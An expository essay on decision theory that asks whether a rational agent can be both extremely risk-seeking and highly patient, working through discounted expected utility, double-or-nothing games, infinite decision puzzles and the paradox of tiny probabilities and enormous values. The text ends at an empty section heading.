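# Combining risk attitudes and time discounting in rational agents

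## What are risk attitudes and time discounting, and how does the standard theory join them?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Almost every significant choice involves the agent's attitudes to risk and time. A risk attitude is the agent's willingness to exchange a sure thing for a gamble, and time discounting is its tendency to give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. Economists and philosophers have written a lot about each, but less about whether a rational agent could hold every combination of the two. The combination that looks least rational is extreme risk-seeking with great concern for the future, because an agent that repeatedly stakes everything seems bound to lose the future it cares about. Whether this combination is in fact irrational depends on what the terms mean and how the standard theory combines both attitudes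 in one formula.

### Attitudes to risk

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes three components: a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome; a set of probabilities; and a rule that a gamble's value is its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes.

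EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a utility function can be derived from an agent's preferences between lotteries if those preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and never ranks them in a circle (transitivity). For any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing the same extra lottery into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, never reverses it (independence). The expected value of the utility function then ranks lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are also what distinguish the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

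A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an average payout of $50. Its value to an agent depends on the shape of u.

| Shape of u | Example | Expected utility of the flip | Sure sum of equal value | Attitude to risk in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | √x | 5 | $25 | Risk-averse |
| Straight | x | 50 | $50 | Risk-neutral |
| Convex (curved up) | x² | 5,000 | $70.71 | Risk-seeking |

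With the square-root function, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the agent would take a sure $26 over the flip. If the function is x² instead, each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before, and the agent would choose the flip over a sure $70.

An agent is always risk-averse about something in particular, such as money. The square-root agent is risk-averse about money but not about utility. No expected-utility maximiser can be risk-averse about utility, because they all value a coin flip between 0 and 10 units of utility at exactly 5. Some philosophers think expected utility theory therefore leaves something out. The encyclopedia's example is a pair of coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at a very large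 gain. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory can represent that preference only with a concave utility function, so it treats the two drinkers alike although they value coffee quite differently.

Two older results strengthen the complaint. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a fair coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and winning any sum at all. If curvature is the only source of caution, mild caution over small stakes therefore implies absurd caution over large ones. In 1953, Maurice Allais found a pattern of preferences that no curvature can produce. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10%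 chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.10·u($5m) to exceed 0.11·u($1m), and the second requires the reverse.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility adds a risk function r, which determines how much weight an agent gives to the better part of a gamble's possible outcomes. With the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the value of the gamble is

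REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ)·[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n,

where r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never decreases. If r(p) = p this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the drinker who enjoys every cup equally values the flip between none and two at r(½)·2, or half a cup, and takes the sure cup. A concave r, such as √p, gives an agent that is risk-seeking about utility itself.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One orthodox strategy is to describe outcomes more finely, so that getting nothing after passing up a certain million includes regret and differs from simply getting nothing. This strategy works, but if theorists may redescribe outcomes at will, the axioms rule out very little. An "extreme risk-seeker" may have a steeply convex utility function or may weight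 the best outcomes by more than their probability. The distinction matters when judging which pairs of attitudes are rational, because an argument against one kind of risk-seeker may not apply to the other.

### Attitudes to time

The discount factor δ is the weight an agent gives to utility one period ahead relative to utility now, so an agent with δ near 1 is patient. At δ = 0.95 per year, a unit of utility ten years away counts for 0.60 of a unit today, and a unit a century away counts for about 0.006. At δ = 0.999, a unit a century away counts for 0.90.

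People also save, wait and plan for reasons unrelated to patience in this sense. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for caring less about a later consequence for any reason, and "time preference" for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Pure time preference is the discounting that remains when a later benefit is as certain and as much needed as an immediate one. An agent may value the future highly because it has little pure time preference, meaning that the date alone hardly matters to it.

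An agent may also value the future highly because it expects to be there. The Scottish economist John Rae observed in 1834 that people in safe occupations and healthy countries tend to be frugal, whereas "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". Sailors face a higher hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that they, or the future they care about, will come to an end. They may therefore save less even if they care about next year as much as anyone else.

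Large stakes can also lead a person to favour the future. Someone who expects to be poor next year has good reason to save, however impatient she is. Irving Fisher recognised in 1930 that the rate at which a person trades this year's consumption for next year's reflects both time preference and diminishing marginal utility. Later economists isolated pure time preference by considering cases where consumption is equal in both years.

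We can rarely tell from a single choice which of these reasons is at work. Given a choice between 10 units of utility now and 30 in twenty years, an agent with δ = 1 and no hazard waits. An agent with δ = 0.95 and no hazard also waits, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36 and 30 × 0.36 is a little under 11. By the same arithmetic, an agent that is indifferent to dates but faces a 5% chance of death each year waits too. If the later prize were 25, only the agent with neither impatience nor hazard would wait.

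Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that pure time preference is a mistake, because prudence requires equal concern for all parts of one's life and a later date is not in itself a reason to care less. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and Frank Ramsey, writing in 1928 about how much a nation should save, condemned discounting later enjoyments as a failure of imagination. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared time with space. Nobody believes that a harm matters less by some percentage per mile, so discounting it by a percentage per year needs a justification beyond mere distance in time. The opposing view, which goes back to David Hume, is that reason finds the means to our ends but does not choose the ends, so a preference for sooner over later is no more open to rational criticism than a taste for coffee. The two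 sides partly address different questions, since Ramsey and Parfit were concerned with what we owe to other people, and an agent that discounts only its own future may be imprudent without being inconsistent. Sidgwick's objection does not apply to the patient risk-seeker, so any fault in it must lie in its attitude to risk or in the combination of that attitude with patience.

### The standard formula

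The standard theory joins the two attitudes by taking the expectation of a discounted sum. Write cₜ for consumption in period t and E for the average over everything that might happen:

V = E[u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + …]

This is discounted expected utility. Paul Samuelson introduced the version without risk in a 1937 note, with δ = 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the pure rate of time preference. Fiévet (2022) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that the note was mainly about how to measure utility and addressed choice over time indirectly. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, denied that the sum had any connection with welfare, and did not recommend the formula as a standard of rationality.

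The axioms came later, in Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), which showed that a few simple postulates about how an agent ranks consumption programmes with no last period imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. One postulate, stationarity, says that if two programmes begin with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving the rest one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates from certain streams to risky ones. According to Frederick and colleagues, neither Samuelson nor Koopmans thought the model psychologically or normatively plausible, and economists adopted it largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. This history matters for anyone who wants to call a departure from the model irrational, because its inventors did not claim that it was a standard of rationality.

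The formula suggests why an endless future and impatience go together. One unit of utility in every period forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 20 at δ = 0.95 and 1,000 at δ = 0.999. At δ = 1, the sum is infinite whether the agent gets one unit or two in every period. So an agent with an endless future and no discounting cannot always rank its options by this sum, even without risk.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that periods can be treated separately. It implies that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on where she ate last night. The assumption has a stranger implication for risks that extend over time. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, imagine an employer who offers a new recruit two contracts. Under one, a single coin flip on the first day fixes her pay at either $10,000 a day or $1 a day for the rest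 of her life. Under the other, the employer flips the coin afresh every morning. On any given day the chance of $10,000 is one half under both contracts, and the formula adds up the days one at a time, so the two contracts have the same value whatever u and δ are. Most people would surely care which contract they got, but a recruit who strictly prefers either one is not maximising discounted expected utility.

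### One curvature with two jobs

Economists often give u a particular form:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), with log c in place of this when γ = 1

Marginal utility is then c^(−γ), and the usual measure of aversion to proportional gambles, −c·u″(c)/u′(c), equals γ at every level of consumption. The agent is risk-averse about consumption if γ is positive, risk-neutral if γ is zero, and risk-seeking if γ is negative.

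Now remove all risk and look at the same agent's choices over time. The amount of consumption next period that just makes up for losing a small unit now is, per unit,

u′(c₀)/(δ·u′(c₁)) = (1/δ)·(c₁/c₀)^γ

When consumption is equal in both periods the ratio c₁/c₀ is 1 and only δ matters. Once consumption is uneven, γ matters too. If the agent will already have twice as much next period and γ = 2, it demands 4/δ later units for each unit it gives up now, because it has little use for still more in the good period. With γ = 0 it demands only 1/δ. So γ measures dislike of uneven consumption, and for positive γ its inverse, 1/γ, is what economists call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Sargent and Stachurski count it among the limitations of the model that a single curvature determines both things. (Recursive models, such as the one due to Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, give risk and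 intertemporal substitution separate parameters.)

The coin-flip table illustrates the double role. Its three utility functions, √x, x and x², belong to this family, with γ = ½, 0 and −1, apart from a constant factor. Now suppose the agent is certain to receive nothing one year and 100 the next, repeatedly. If δ is close to 1, the steady yearly income of equal value is close to 25, 50 or 70.71 respectively, as in the table. The figures match because a payoff received in half of the years enters the sum in the same way as a payoff received with probability one half.

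A risk-seeker in this model must therefore prefer an income that varies from year to year to a steady one. The agent with γ = −1 would refuse a steady 70 a year in favour of an income that alternates between 100 and nothing. Patience does not moderate this preference. Over two years, receiving 50 in each is worth 1,250·(1 + δ), while receiving nothing in the first and 100 in the second is worth 5,000·δ, so the agent chooses to have nothing in the first year whenever δ is above one third.

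This is hard to believe as psychology. Many people buy lottery tickets and also want dinner every night, and no value of γ describes them. But γ ties attitude to risk to attitude to unevenness over time, not to patience. Patience depends on δ, a separate number, and the formula allows any γ with any δ below 1 as long as the sum stays finite. Discounted expected utility therefore does not directly rule out an agent who is both patient and risk-seeking.

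### What "irrational" can mean

A critic who calls a pair of attitudes irrational may mean that it breaks an axiom, or that it leaves the agent with options whose values it cannot compare. The St Petersburg game is the classic example of the second problem. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the game pays 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on flip n. Each possible outcome contributes one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Adding one unit to every payoff makes the game better however the coin lands, but expected utility ranks the two games as equal. Breaking an axiom is a weaker charge, because it has force only if the agent had reason to obey the axiom. Frederick and colleagues note that people who depart from discounted utility do not regard their choices as errors, and need not be violating any principle they think they should uphold.

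Another meaning is that someone could exploit the agent. A person whose discount rate is low for distant delays and high for short ones might pay a dollar today to swap a smaller prize in 2035 for a larger one in 2036. When 2035 arrives, she might pay another dollar to swap back, leaving her with the original prize and two dollars less. Theories that depart from expected utility face a similar worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Peter Hammond (1988) that agents who do not maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or not purely concerned with consequences. Defenders of the rival theories answer that their agents can avoid being exploited, or that being exploited is not irrational.

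The critic may instead mean that the attitudes defeat the agent's own aims. An agent could satisfy every axiom, be impossible to exploit, and still follow a policy that almost certainly destroys what it most wants to keep. This is the most natural complaint against a patient risk-seeker, and the hardest to establish. If the agent, by its own utility function, prefers a tiny chance of an enormous future to a secure modest one, then the gamble was worth taking by its own standard, even if it loses everything. To show self-defeat, the critic has to identify an aim of the agent's that isn't already reflected in its attitude to risk.

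## Is it irrational to be extremely risk-seeking and also to value the future highly?

The prize determines whether a patient risk-seeker is bound to gamble away the future it cares about. Patience makes the agent refuse to risk its whole future for a fixed prize, but if the prize grows with what the agent has already won, patience can keep it playing until it has nothing.

### A prize of fixed size

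Suppose an agent expects one unit of utility in every period after this one, for ever. That future is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, the value of an endless stream less the unit for the present period. Someone now offers the agent a gamble. With probability 0.9 it gains G units of utility at once and keeps its future. With probability 0.1 it gains nothing and loses every later period, which is ruin: a loss after which no further gain is possible. The agent should accept if

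0.9 × [G + δ/(1 − δ)] > δ/(1 − δ), which means G > (0.1/0.9) × δ/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor δ | Value of the future today | Smallest prize worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 111 |

Risk-seeking has the opposite effect, making the agent willing to accept a smaller prize. Suppose the prize is X units of consumption, the agent has nothing else to consume now, and its utility is u(c) = c^k, where k above 1 means that it is risk-seeking about consumption. Then G = X^k. At δ = 0.999, a risk-neutral agent needs a prize of 111 units, an agent with k = 2 needs about 10.5, and an agent with k = 3 needs about 4.8. But for any prize and any k, however large, there is some δ below 1 at which the agent declines. For example, the agent with k = 3 gets 1,000 units of utility from a prize of 10 but still declines if δ is 0.9999.

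Repeating the offer doesn't change this. If the same gamble comes back every period, always accepting beats always refusing exactly when G exceeds the figure in the table. An impatient agent with δ = 0.9 that can win 2 units each time will accept every time, which gives it about a 1 in 194 chance of surviving fifty rounds. The more patient agent, with δ = 0.999, will refuse all fifty gambles.

An argument about human extinction that circulates online relies on the same mechanism. Suppose that once a century some party to a conflict uses a technology with a three-in-a-million chance of ending all life, because it cares more about winning than about so small a risk. Life would then last about 33 million years on average, which is short by geological standards. According to the argument, rational decision-makers will keep taking such risks because they discount the future. With a yearly discount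 factor of δ = 0.95, everything after the first century carries 0.6% of the weight of an endless constant future. If the argument works, it is a reason not to discount the future, but it gives no reason to think that combining patience with risk-seeking is a mistake.

Patience protects an agent's future only if the prize doesn't grow along with the future at stake, and many prizes are lasting. If a gamble offers a permanent improvement by a fraction g in every period, starting with the next, and carries a probability p of ruin, the agent compares (1 − p)(1 + g) times the value of its future with the value of its future. The discount factor δ cancels, so the agent accepts whenever g exceeds p/(1 − p). A 1% chance of losing everything is then worth taking for a permanent gain of slightly over 1%, whether δ is 0.5 or 0.999.

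### A prize that grows with the stake

Now let the agent start with wealth of 1. Once per period it may stake all of it on a fair coin, for double or nothing. It enjoys its wealth on the date it stops, and its utility is then w^k. A plan to stop after t rounds pays off only if the agent wins all t of them, which has probability 2^(−t). Its wealth is then 2^t, its utility is 2^(kt), and the delay reduces the value by δ^t. The plan is worth

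V(t) = δ^t × 2^(−t) × 2^(kt) = (δ × 2^(k−1))^t.

Everything depends on whether the number in the bracket is above 1. It is above 1 if δ exceeds 2^(1−k), which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 3. Below that threshold the agent does best to cash out at once. Above it every extra round makes the plan more valuable, so for any stopping date a later one is better and none is best. The values for k = 2 and δ = 0.95 grow quickly:

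| Plan | Chance of ending with anything | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cash out now | 1 | 1 |
| Stop after 1 round | 1 in 2 | 1.9 |
| Stop after 10 rounds | 1 in 1,024 | 613 |
| Stop after 20 rounds | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 376,000 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 |

An agent that is always willing to play one more round never stops, and an agent that never stops loses everything with probability 1.

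This is the clearest precise version of the claim that risk-seeking and patience should not be combined. Each attitude alone is harmless in this game. A risk-neutral agent has k = 1 and a threshold of 1, so the slightest impatience makes it cash out. A risk-seeking but impatient agent, with k = 2 and δ = 0.4, also cashes out. An agent with both attitudes keeps playing, even if neither is extreme. At δ = 0.95 any k above 1.07 is enough, and at δ = 0.99 any k above 1.015. An agent with k = 10 keeps playing at any δ above 0.002, which hardly requires patience.

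The threshold 2^(1−k) is specific to the coin bet, so it can't serve as a general limit on a rational agent's δ for a given k. If each round instead multiplies the agent's wealth by m with probability q and otherwise ruins it, the threshold becomes 1/(q × m^k). Better odds lower the threshold, so a pair of attitudes that is safe in one gamble can be unsafe in another. A joint constraint on the two attitudes that kept the agent safe in every such gamble would have to forbid much more than risk-seeking.

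### Ruin without a taste for risk

In *Triple or nothing paradox*, an internet forum post, a casino offers a bet on a fair coin that triples the player's money on heads and takes all of it on tails. The threshold for δ is now 2/3 for an agent that is risk-neutral about money. Even a risk-averse agent with k = 0.7 keeps playing if δ is above about 0.93. A player who accepts every round still loses everything with probability 1.

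The online discussion that contains the extinction argument also describes a card game with an endless deck. Half of the cards have a star, which doubles the player's utility for the rest of its life. One card in ten has a skull, which kills the player. The rest do nothing. Each draw multiplies expected utility by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, and the chance of surviving n draws is 0.9^n. Twenty draws multiply expected utility by about 837 and leave the player alive with probability 0.12. Because the prizes are in utility rather than money, an expected-utility maximiser cannot decline on the ground that it dislikes risk.

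The best-known game of this kind comes from the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried felt strongly that they should. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the two Earths would not interact, since people from one might eventually have settled the other, but he accepted the hypothetical with such caveats set aside. When Cowen suggested that he would play himself into nonexistence, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

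Each round of Cowen's game multiplies expected value by 1.02. Ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is then about one in 840. Thirty-five rounds double it, with a survival chance of about one in 17 billion. Bankman-Fried's reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, because some chance of a vast existence always remains. It is wrong for the policy Cowen described, which was to keep playing forever, because that chance is then zero. Bankman-Fried was defending only risk neutrality about welfare, not a taste for risk. His position also requires a lot of patience, since with one round a year, a discount factor below 0.98 would have made him decline.

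An agent can keep gambling without either attitude if whoever runs the game can raise the prize at will. Van der Rijt (2006), in *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus*, imagines the Devil offering a perfectly rational and risk-averse man a wager that multiplies his wealth by 100 with probability 99.9% and otherwise takes everything. If a hundredfold increase no longer tempts him at some level of wealth, the Devil raises the multiplier. Van der Rijt proves that the Devil can always make the wager worth taking this way if and only if the man's utility function has no upper bound. Let p be the chance of winning a round. Without an upper bound, for any wealth x some larger wealth y has utility above U(x)/p, so the wager on y is worth taking. If utility has a least upper bound M, a man whose utility has reached p × M can gain nothing from a further wager at those odds. The Devil can also keep the expected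 gain from any number of rounds as small as he likes.

The proof works for every p strictly between 0 and 1. If the man has to wait a period for each result and discounts by a factor of δ, then δ × p replaces p, and it also lies between 0 and 1. So an agent can end up like him even if it is impatient and risk-averse, as long as a large enough prize would always be worth the risk and the wait.

### When no plan is best

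One could call the agent irrational in these games because it has no best plan or because it follows a plan that ruins it.

An agent can lack a best plan even without gambling. A commenter on *Triple or nothing paradox* compares the casino to an offer to name a number and receive that much wealth. This offer involves no risk or delay, but anyone who always wants more wealth has no best answer. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a similar offer, in which God lets you live for any finite time you choose. They conclude that the question "What should I do?" has no single answer in such cases. Decision theory can only rank the options, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one. If they are right, the lack of a best plan is due to the problem rather than a defect in the agent.

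Following a ruinous plan looks worse, but this can also happen without risk. *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (Barrett and Arntzenius, 1999) describes an agent who makes the largest possible profit on each of an endless series of transactions and ends up worse off than one who makes the smallest. *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (García Fronti, 2008) gives a simplified version. A bank has an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each exchange the agent may take the top bill, or it may take the top three and hand back the lowest-numbered bill it holds. The first option nets $1 and the second nets $2, so the second earns twice as much over any finite number of exchanges. But if the exchanges take place at the start of a minute, after half of it, after three quarters, and so on, there are infinitely many before the minute is over. An agent that always takes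 three bills hands back bill 1 at the first exchange, bill 2 at the second, and so on for every bill in the stack. It ends up with nothing, whereas an agent that takes one bill at a time ends up with the whole stack.

Critics denied that the story makes sense. Mark Machina argued that it leaves the state of affairs at the end of the minute undefined, and Myron Pulier argued that the infinite sum of the agent's winnings is undefined. Barrett and Arntzenius defended the puzzle in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002). According to García Fronti, they answered that the puzzle needs no infinite sum, because one can work out where every bill ends up by tracing its path to the agent and back to the bank. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If so, choosing the best option at every step can lead to the worst final result even when no chance is involved, and the ruin of the patient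 risk-seeker is one case of a wider problem with endless series of choices.

The games of chance share the feature that makes the banknote puzzle work. The value of the plan rises without limit as the stopping date moves later, but it is zero if the player never stops. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* is about this kind of discontinuity at infinity. Van der Rijt overlooks it, valuing the plan of never stopping at the limit of the values of the finite plans, and so calls that plan the dominant strategy. Commenters on *Triple or nothing paradox* disagree about whether playing for ever is worth infinity or zero. It is worth zero, because a player who never stops ends with nothing with probability 1. (This mistake doesn't affect van der Rijt's theorem, since the Devil only needs each separate wager to be attractive.) Expected utility theory therefore ranks playing for ever below cashing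 out at once.

An agent arrives at the worst plan by comparing, in each round, cashing out now with playing once more and then cashing out. It finds the second better, plays, and then does not cash out. Arntzenius and his co-authors find the same mistake in their own examples, where the decision-maker fails to consider which later offers it will accept. Now suppose an agent above the threshold in the doubling game does look ahead. If it expects to stop at some later round, it should play now, because waiting for that round is worth more than cashing out. If it expects never to stop, it should cash out now. No pattern of playing and stopping fits both conditions. If the pattern has a last stopping round, the agent should cash out in the rounds after it but doesn't. If there is always another stopping round ahead, the agent should wait for the next one instead of stopping. And if the agent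 never stops, it should have cashed out in the first round.

An agent can avoid this problem by committing to a stopping date in advance. Arntzenius and colleagues strongly emphasize the ability to make such commitments. In their example of Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, and God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece gets her more apple, whatever she does about the others. If she believes that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, and so she is expelled. They say that Eve is not irrational but suffers because she cannot bind herself.

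In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) agrees that Eve would avoid the disaster if she could bind herself, but he doubts that this excuses a theory that tells her to walk into a disaster she foresees. For cases with no best option, he assumes a satisficing rule that lets the agent take any option whose expected utility is above some very high figure. Such a rule would get the doubling agent to stop, but it wouldn't make the agent prudent. With k = 2, δ = 0.95 and a target of a million units, the agent has to commit to 22 rounds, and its chance of keeping anything is about one in four million.

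### Ending the game

No actual agent can flip coins for ever. If the game lasts at most T rounds, the doubling agent has a best plan, which is to play every round whenever δ is above the threshold. This removes the paradox, but with thirty rounds the best plan ruins the agent with a probability of more than 99.9999999%. A limit on the bank's money also caps the number of doublings. A player who starts with $1,000 against a bank that can pay $100 trillion can double the money at most 36 times, and the probability of winning all 36 rounds is about one in 69 billion.

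Pruss (2022), in *Expected utility maximization*, argues that the following game should trouble us even when it is finite. On day n, an agent may give up half a unit of utility for a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units, so each bet has an expected gain of half a unit. An agent that accepts every day for ever will almost surely win only finitely many times and lose half a unit on every other day. If the game instead stops after 200 days and 100 have passed, the remaining bets have an expected gain of 50 units. But the chance of winning any of them is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and an agent that wins none loses 50 units. Pruss thinks it reasonable to neglect so small a chance and refuse to play. A bettor who maximised the growth rate of its wealth would likewise never stake all of it.

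Someone who tells the agent to refuse the gamble is proposing a standard other than the agent's own utilities. Nothing in the finite game suggests that the agent is incoherent. The only objection left is the feeling that nobody should give up a good thing for a tiny chance of a vast one.

A bounded utility function, one that never rises above some ceiling M, also removes the threshold, because doubling an already large fortune then adds little utility. Another round of double or nothing is worth at most δ × M/2, so the agent cashes out once its utility reaches that level. It therefore has a best stopping date however patient it is.

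Yet an agent whose utility has a ceiling can still gamble a great deal before reaching it. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.95 and utility w², capped at 1,000,000. Starting from wealth of 1, its best plan is to play ten rounds and stop at 1,024, which it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching. The plan has a discounted expected utility of about 585, compared with 1 for cashing out immediately.

A ceiling on utility also restricts the agent's attitude to risk directly. A utility function that rises and curves upward at every level of wealth eventually exceeds any ceiling, so no agent with bounded utility can be risk-seeking at all levels of wealth. A rule requiring bounded utility would therefore rule out w² and w³ however patient the agent is, so it is not a joint constraint on risk attitude and time discounting. It would also rule out the risk-neutral agent and some risk-averse ones, such as the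 square-root agent, whose utility rises slowly but without limit.

### The price of a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, calculate what an agent gives up by having a ceiling on value. They imagine you on your deathbed, holding a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and keep accepting further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die shortly afterwards.

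Suppose you can repeatedly exchange a ticket for one with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. Each exchange looks good, but making them all leaves you with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, which looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. A theory is *reckless* if, for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better than the first payoff for certain. It is *timid* if, for any percentage reduction in probability, however small, some chance of a finite payoff is no worse than the reduced chance of any other finite payoff, however large. It is *non-transitive* if it ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If a theory is not timid, then at every step a large enough prize makes up for a small enough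 reduction in probability. If it is also transitive, the last ticket in a long enough chain of exchanges is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Under expected utility theory, an agent is reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid otherwise. Buchak's theory does not avoid the choice between the two. With her risk function r, a chance p of a prize x is worth r(p) × u(x). However small r(p) is, it is positive, so a large enough u(x) makes up for it. An agent that is very risk-averse in Buchak's sense is therefore still reckless if its utility is unbounded.

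Patience affects how many of the devil's exchanges an agent accepts, even if the agent has no taste for risk. Suppose that every year of happy life has utility 1. If the agent discounts later years, even an endless life has a finite value. At δ = 0.95 the agent accepts three exchanges and keeps a ticket for 1,000 years. At δ = 0.999 it accepts a fourth and stops at 10,000 years. At δ = 1 the value of a longer life has no upper limit, and the agent accepts all 50,000 exchanges. Valuing the future as highly as possible therefore leads to near-certain death, through a chain of exchanges that each seem sensible. A small amount of discounting stops the chain early, but only because the prize is extra years of life in the future. If the devil offered to save lives today instead, discounting would not affect the choice.

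Beckstead and Thomas give several reasons not to accept timidity. One involves a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would surely be an improvement if a win instead saved 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. Each further change of this kind multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one fewer life in the rare case. After a thousand changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this ticket is no better than the original. If so, it must also imply that at least one of the thousand changes was not an improvement.

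Timidity also makes the value of helping people depend on what happens far away. If value has a ceiling, and a great many good things have already happened in other galaxies, the world may be so close to the ceiling that ending extreme poverty on Earth would have only trivial value. Timidity also leads to extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life come close to the ceiling. Then a coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and one hour of misery is better than a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and two hours of misery, because the extra happy years add less value than the extra hour of misery takes away.

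Even with a ceiling, an agent may still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot completely rule out that its happy past was made up. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is near the ceiling, and a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. A benefit for a few people that arrives only if the past was terrible might then be the better choice, even though it is very unlikely to arrive.

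Recklessness has its own problems, and they are more serious than the apparent foolishness of the gambler on the deathbed. For any prize x₀, there is a prize x₁ so large that a reckless agent prefers a half chance of it to x₀ for certain, then a prize x₂ so large that the agent prefers a quarter chance of it to x₁ for certain, and so on. The agent must therefore think that a gamble paying x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and so on is better than every prize it could pay. Whatever the agent won, it would want to hand back its winnings and play again. This violates the principle that if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other prospect. Since the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes, the principle would make it better than itself. Arntzenius and colleagues show that an agent with unbounded utility can also be exploited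 through infinite series of bets, though they would rather accept this than put an upper limit on utility.

A reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff. This is because it already prefers the same chance of some finite payoff, and an infinite payoff is better still. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he no longer knew what the right framework was when it came to infinity. Beckstead and Thomas allow that our intuitions about enormous numbers may be unreliable, and that in practice we would suspect a trick in any offer like the devil's. They don't say which of the three properties to accept, though they are inclined to keep transitivity.

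### How much of the charge is left

Extreme risk-seeking does not make a patient agent irrational in every choice. In the gamble with a fixed prize, for example, a sufficiently patient agent protects its future even if it is extremely risk-seeking. In the endless double-or-nothing game, however, every agent with δ above 2^(1−k) lacks a best stopping date. To conclude that such an agent is irrational, a critic must also assume that a rational agent always has a best option. That assumption would also make it irrational to prefer naming larger numbers, since there is no largest number to name.

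A better criticism applies to the agent that accepts every round. Such an agent defeats its own aim, because its own utility function ranks never stopping last. This is a real failing in an agent that could have committed itself to a stopping date. But the failing lies in deciding one round at a time, and the risk-averse man who deals with van der Rijt's Devil shares it. An agent with the same k and δ that could hold to a plan would not deserve the criticism.

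If the game is certain to end, even this charge no longer applies, because the agent that plays all thirty rounds has a coherent plan and carries it out, though it almost certainly loses everything. Anyone who still thinks the agent is irrational is objecting to recklessness itself. That objection may be sound, but it applies equally to a risk-neutral agent that takes the devil's tickets. Anyone who makes it must either give up transitivity or explain which of the devil's offers the agent should have refused first.

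## Does a long series of choices require a particular attitude to risk?

Someone who refuses a favourable bet once loses little, but someone who refuses it every week for a lifetime almost certainly ends up poorer than if they had accepted it. For this kind of reason, some writers argue that an agent with a long future must give up its attitude to single gambles. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the results add up, as they do if the agent bets $100 every week, or multiply, as they do if it bets a fifth of its wealth every week.

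### Bets that add up

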